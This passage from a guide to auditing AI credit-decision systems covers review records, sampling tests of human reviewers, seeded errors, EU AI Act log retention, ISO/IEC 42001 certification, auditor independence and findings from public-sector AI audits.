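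| Alarm ticket | Times, checks, cause, action and who accepted the closure | Did anyone respond properly? |
| Change approval | What changed, the test results, who approved it and who installed it | Which version was running, and who allowed it? |

The approval date for a threshold is easy to leave out. If renters reach 63% of applicants and someone then raises the threshold from 60% to 65%, the next report will show no breach. An auditor can detect the change only from a dated history of the thresholds.

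The records should also share an application number, so that an auditor can follow one case from the form to the letter. If the review software numbers files differently from the loan system, the lender may have every record in the table and still be unable to show that a person considered a particular refusal.

### Two completed records

This is how the lender might record one ordinary review:

| Field | Entry |
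|---|---|
| Application | 48213: £6,000 over three years |
| Model | Version 3.2; refuse; 0.46 probability that an expert would grant |
| Reason for review | Among the least certain fifth |
| Reviewer | R3 |
| Opened and decided | 10 March 2026, 10:04 to 10:19 |
| Documents opened | Application form, two payslips, three bank statements |
| First opinion, before seeing the model's answer | Grant |
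| Final decision | Grant (override) |
| Reason | "Form counts one of two jobs. Payslips total £2,150 a month, not £1,240. Repayments affordable." |
| Letter sent | 10 March 2026, 14:00 |

The reviewer enters only the two opinions and the reason, and software fills in the rest. The times show that the review came before the letter, so it could still affect the outcome. An auditor can check the reason by opening the payslips and adding them up, but could not check a reason like "Reviewed in full, decision appropriate." Reviewers can see the record, so it does not show whether the file was a seeded error, and the lender keeps the list of seeded errors elsewhere.

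The second record follows the lender's response plan for a Level 1 alarm:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure and threshold | Renters' share of weekly applications; alarm above 60%, approved 1 December 2025 |
| Value | 63% (1,449 of 2,300), week ending 8 March 2026 |
| Raised | Monday 9 March, 08:00 |
| Acknowledged | 9 March, 11:20, by the model's owner |
| Checks | 20 forms matched the values the model received; 100 old applications got the same answers as before; the log of business events shows an advertising campaign aimed at renters from 2 March |
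| Cause | The campaign |
| Action | No change to the model; report renters' error rate separately in the monthly rechecks until June |
| Closed | 12 March, after the deputy head of credit risk accepted the cause |

The campaign explains why there are more renters, but it doesn't show whether the model's predictions are accurate for the new ones. The action promised in the ticket addresses that question, so an auditor should ask for the monthly results as well as the ticket, because staff can easily forget the promise once they close the ticket.

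### Testing the design

An auditor normally tests the design first, because checking whether staff followed a procedure is of little use if the procedure could not have worked. For example, the lender's rule is that a person decides the least certain fifth of applications before any letter goes out. The auditor starts with the harms in the tier decision, such as wrongful refusals, and asks whether the rule would reduce them if everyone followed it perfectly.

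The auditor then does a walkthrough, following one application from start to finish and asking at each step who acts, what evidence they have and what they are allowed to change. Much of the lender's procedure would pass. The five reviewers can open the payslips and override the model, and they have time for 2,200 files a month when the lender expects to send 2,160.

But if the software sends out unreviewed refusals after two days, this design fault means some applicants will receive one in a busy week even though no member of staff has broken a rule. The auditor can confirm the fault by submitting a dummy application to a test copy of the system and leaving it unreviewed for three days.

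The auditor should also ask about the 160 errors a month that fall outside the least certain fifth. These errors do not make the design faulty, because reviewing every application would cost more than it saved. But someone with authority should have accepted the remaining risk in writing.

Sometimes auditors can't count departures from a procedure because the organization doesn't have one. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office, which audits the federal government, reported that the country's tax office had no process for checking whether its AI models had drifted. The tax office also had not defined which measurements should lead staff to retrain or withdraw a model.

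### Testing the operation

To test whether reviewers followed the procedure over a year, the auditor first defines what counts as a departure from it. For the lender, a departure might be a missing review, a letter sent before the review ended, a payslip left unopened or a blank reason. The auditor then draws 60 cases at random from the year's 25,920 referrals and checks each one for departures.

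If the true departure rate is p, the chance of finding none in 60 cases is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%. If the auditor finds no departures, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. Each departure they do find raises that upper limit:

| Departures found in 60 cases | Upper limit on the departure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
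| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% |

Even the best result is consistent with almost 1,300 departures a year. To bring the limit below 2%, the auditor would need 149 cases without a departure. The auditor should base the sample size on the departure rate the lender can tolerate, and fix both before looking at any files.

The list an auditor samples from also affects whether the audit finds missed reviews. Suppose 5% of referred files pass their deadline without a review. A sample of completed review records would include none of these files, because they have no review record. A sample of 60 from the system log's list of referrals would include three on average.

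Random samples can also miss short failures. If reviewers abandoned the procedure for one week, a random sample of 60 cases from the whole year would include none from that week 31% of the time. With electronic records, the auditor can use software to check simple conditions in all 25,920 cases, such as whether any letter went out before its review ended. The auditor can then use the sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the stated reason fits the evidence.

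Alarms and model changes are usually rare enough that an auditor can check every one. If the lender had eight alarms in a year, the auditor can read all eight tickets.

### What a clean sample leaves open

A reviewer could open every payslip, spend 15 minutes on each file, write a plausible reason and still agree with the model every time. All 60 cases would pass. The test shows that staff followed the procedure, but not that they caught any errors.

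Measuring the share of model errors that reviewers catch requires knowing the right answers. The auditor could have an expert fully recheck the 60 files, but they would contain only about seven model errors, too few for a useful estimate. Seeded errors work better because the auditor can choose how many to plant. The auditor can also use the lender's own seeded-error results, after checking that the errors were realistic and that the results include every planted error that reviewers missed.

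New York's State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, showed how much an auditor can find by repeating a review. A New York City law requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller examined the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

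Some of the 17 may not be real violations. If they all are, and they include the one the department found, its reviewers caught about 6% of them. The Comptroller also found that the department did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, which likely explains why its reviewers found only one.

The same audit tested the complaints route with calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The lender's auditor could similarly submit a few test appeals and time the replies.

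### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, contain the main record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. These duties apply to credit models from December 2027.

| Who | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Technical and quality-management documents | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
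| Provider | Automatic logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |

Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change how long logs must be kept. The deployer's minimum after the July 2026 amendments is still six months, the same as in the European Commission's summary of the earlier text. Financial institutions covered by the EU's internal governance rules must keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires.

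Six months would be too short a retention period for the lender because repayment results arrive after twelve months. By then, it would have deleted its record of the inputs and model version behind each loan that defaulted. Because the retention period must suit the system's purpose, the lender has reason to keep logs until those results have arrived and someone has audited them, which might take 18 months to two years.

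The Act also lets the organisation decide much of what the review record contains. A high-risk system must be able to record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation, but the Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A credit model's automatic log might contain only the model's answer, so a lender that kept its logs for the required six months could still have no record of what its reviewers did.

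### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting failures. A certification body, separate from the standard's publisher, examines a sample of evidence and certifies that the organisation's management system meets the requirements.

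The certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope. A supplier might include the team that builds its fraud model and leave out the one that builds its credit model. A buyer should therefore read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it excluded others.

Certification does not show that a particular model is accurate, that reviewers catch a given share of its errors, or that a system complies with the law. A certified lender could set a target catch rate of 50%, measure 30%, record the failure and begin a plan to correct it. Its management system would be working as the standard intends, even though its reviewers missed most of the errors.

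Auditors can also use the standard as a checklist, even without certification. The Australian auditors drew on it, along with government ethics principles and the tax office's own policies, to decide what evidence to look for.

### Internal audit and independence

Internal auditors work for the organisation but do not run the controls they examine. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve says that internal auditors would generally not repeat model development or validation. They judge whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and effectively, and whether staff carry out its policies.

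At the lender, the validation team would fully recheck 680 files to estimate the model's error rate. Internal audit would check that the team drew the files at random, hid the model's answers from the expert, and reported the result to someone who could act on it. The auditors might repeat 20 of the rechecks to test the team's work, but they would not produce their own estimate of the error rate.

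Auditors are not independent if they examine their own work, so an auditor who designed the lender's seeded-error programme last year should not assess it this year. Auditors also need to choose their own samples, see the original records and report to the board or its audit committee. If the head of lending can edit the report or set the auditor's bonus, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

Australian auditors found that for two of the 14 models they examined, the tax office had not separated the people who built the software from those who put it into service. A developer who can install their own changes can bypass the approval that an auditor later relies on.

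An independent audit can still miss important problems if its scope is too narrow. New York's hiring law requires an independent auditor, but *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the required audits measure only one type of bias, covering race and gender. A tool that chose candidates at random would, on average, show no such bias but would be useless for finding good employees. An outside auditor's report to the lender could have the same weakness if the lender wrote the scope, so the board should approve the scope as well as read the conclusions.

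### What public audits have found

Several public auditors have found that organisations could not produce a complete list of their AI systems. In 2024, the Dutch national audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested (Dutch News, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% appeared in its official register of algorithms.

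In Australia, the New South Wales audit office examined ten state agencies with more significant AI use. All ten kept a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, an account of the 2026 report in the trade publication IDM. New York City still had no complete AI inventory in April 2026, three years after the State Comptroller first criticised its AI governance. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city relied on agencies to report their own systems and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

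MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the US Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one every year. The agency had an internal list of 21 uses for 2024. According to FedScoop, officials told GAO auditors that, as of March 2025, the agency had retired, paused or never deployed each of them. If that is right, the missing inventories matter less, but outsiders could not check without a published list.

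An auditor cannot sample an AI system that is missing from the inventory, so it helps to look for AI use in records kept for other purposes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports data from a security tool showing that government staff visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. The tool rated 244 of them unsafe. The lender's auditor could check the inventory against network traffic and supplier invoices.

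The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met all the court's basic requirements. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and the police did not check a crime-forecasting system for bias. The court chose the algorithms partly for their risk and their effect on the public, so three in nine is not an estimate for Dutch government algorithms in general. Algorithms that make important decisions can still meet the requirements. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that one of the three that passed automatically decides whether people are medically fit to drive.

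The Australian audit shows how an organisation can stop producing evidence about an AI model once the model is launched. The tax office had 43 of its own AI models in use in May 2024, and the auditors examined the 14 it had put into service since July 2023.

| Evidence | Models with it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Business approval before launch | 14 |
| Signed memo closing technical tests | 12 |
| Measures of technical performance | 1 |
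| Monitoring of the effect on business results | 0 |

The tax office said technical measures were hard to develop for ten of the models, which look for patterns in unlabeled data. It could still have tracked their inputs and outputs. All 14 models had been in use for less than a year, which may explain why only one had an evaluation, but monitoring should start at launch. The office agreed to all seven recommendations and planned to have a common approach to monitoring by December 2026.

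The tax office did report results for two older models that select work-expense claims for review. Officials adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of closed cases for one model and 99.60% for the other. These figures suggest that officials rarely waste time on cases the models select. They do not show how many wrong claims the models missed, because officials did not review unselected claims. The office's regular reports also omitted results from before the models were introduced, so readers could not tell whether the models had improved anything.

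These audits mostly tested whether controls and documents existed. The Australian audit office said it would focus on governance while it built the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work. Because records were missing, neither the tax office nor its auditors could show that the tax office's models performed well, although the missing records don't prove that the models performed badly.

### Logs that contain personal data

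A useful log of a loan decision records the applicant's income, debts and perhaps health. Keeping the log helps an auditor reconstruct the decision, but can harm the applicant if someone steals or misuses it. The Australian tax office told its auditors about a similar conflict. It stored old versions of its models' code, but reproducing a result also required the data from that time, which it did not want to keep longer than necessary.

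The lender can reduce the risk by storing each document once and putting a reference to it in the review record. It can hide names from auditors who don't need them, log everyone who opens a file, and delete files on a fixed schedule. It should suspend deletion for cases under appeal or investigation.

Deleting data can make an AI system's errors harder to monitor. In New South Wales, an AI system checks roadside photographs for seatbelt offences. IDM reports that the agency promptly deletes images in which the system finds no offence, crops and blurs the others, and has at least three people review each potential offence before it issues a fine. This protects drivers' privacy and guards against wrongful fines, but after deletion nobody can check how many offences the system missed. If a person checked a small random sample of these images before the agency deleted them, the agency could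 estimate that number without storing everyone's photograph.

### Records written for the auditor

Reviewers who know that an auditor will read their reasons may write them to satisfy the auditor. If 40 of the 60 sampled files contain the same sentence, the reviewers probably pasted it in. Other warning signs are a batch of alarm tickets closed the day before the audit and reasons that mention nothing specific to the applicant.

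The lender can make records harder to stage by having software add the times and by storing the log where reviewers and the model's owner can't edit it. Corrections should appear as new entries beside the old ones. The auditor should choose cases without notice and compare each written reason with the documents the reviewer opened. A reason that cites a bank statement is doubtful if the reviewer never opened the statement.

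Asking for longer records could make review worse. If a new form added three minutes to each 15-minute review, the lender's five reviewers could handle only 1,833 files a month, fewer than the 2,160 they receive. They would have to let files wait or spend less time looking for errors. The lender should add a field only if it can name the question the field would help an auditor answer.

### Suppliers who withhold information

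A deployer that buys its model may never see the code, the training data or the supplier's internal test results. SR 26-2 accepts that suppliers may keep these secret, but still expects banks to understand a purchased model and monitor its results. The lender can do much of this alone by fully rechecking decisions, rerunning old applications and planting errors in its own review queue. But it may need the supplier's help to tell why the model failed or which version was running.

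The best time to ask for that help is before signing the contract. The lender should require notice of every version change, access to logs, test results for applicants like its own, and a right for an independent auditor to inspect anything the supplier will not send. Only one of the ten agencies in New South Wales had considered AI in its purchasing documents and contracts. In the Netherlands, two of the nine organisations had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its algorithm correctly judged the quality of passport photographs.

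A contract term is of little use if the buyer waives it. Ontario invited bids for AI scribes, which draft medical notes for doctors, and approved 20 vendors. Eleven had submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five had not supplied the threat and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required. Those documents would not have settled whether the notes were accurate. The province's evaluators had seen errors in the notes from most of the approved vendors' systems, including invented information.

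If a supplier refuses to provide essential evidence, the lender should record the refusal in the system's inventory entry and assume the worst when it sets the tier, as it would for any other unknown. It may then need to review more decisions, limit the system to small loans or buy a different one.
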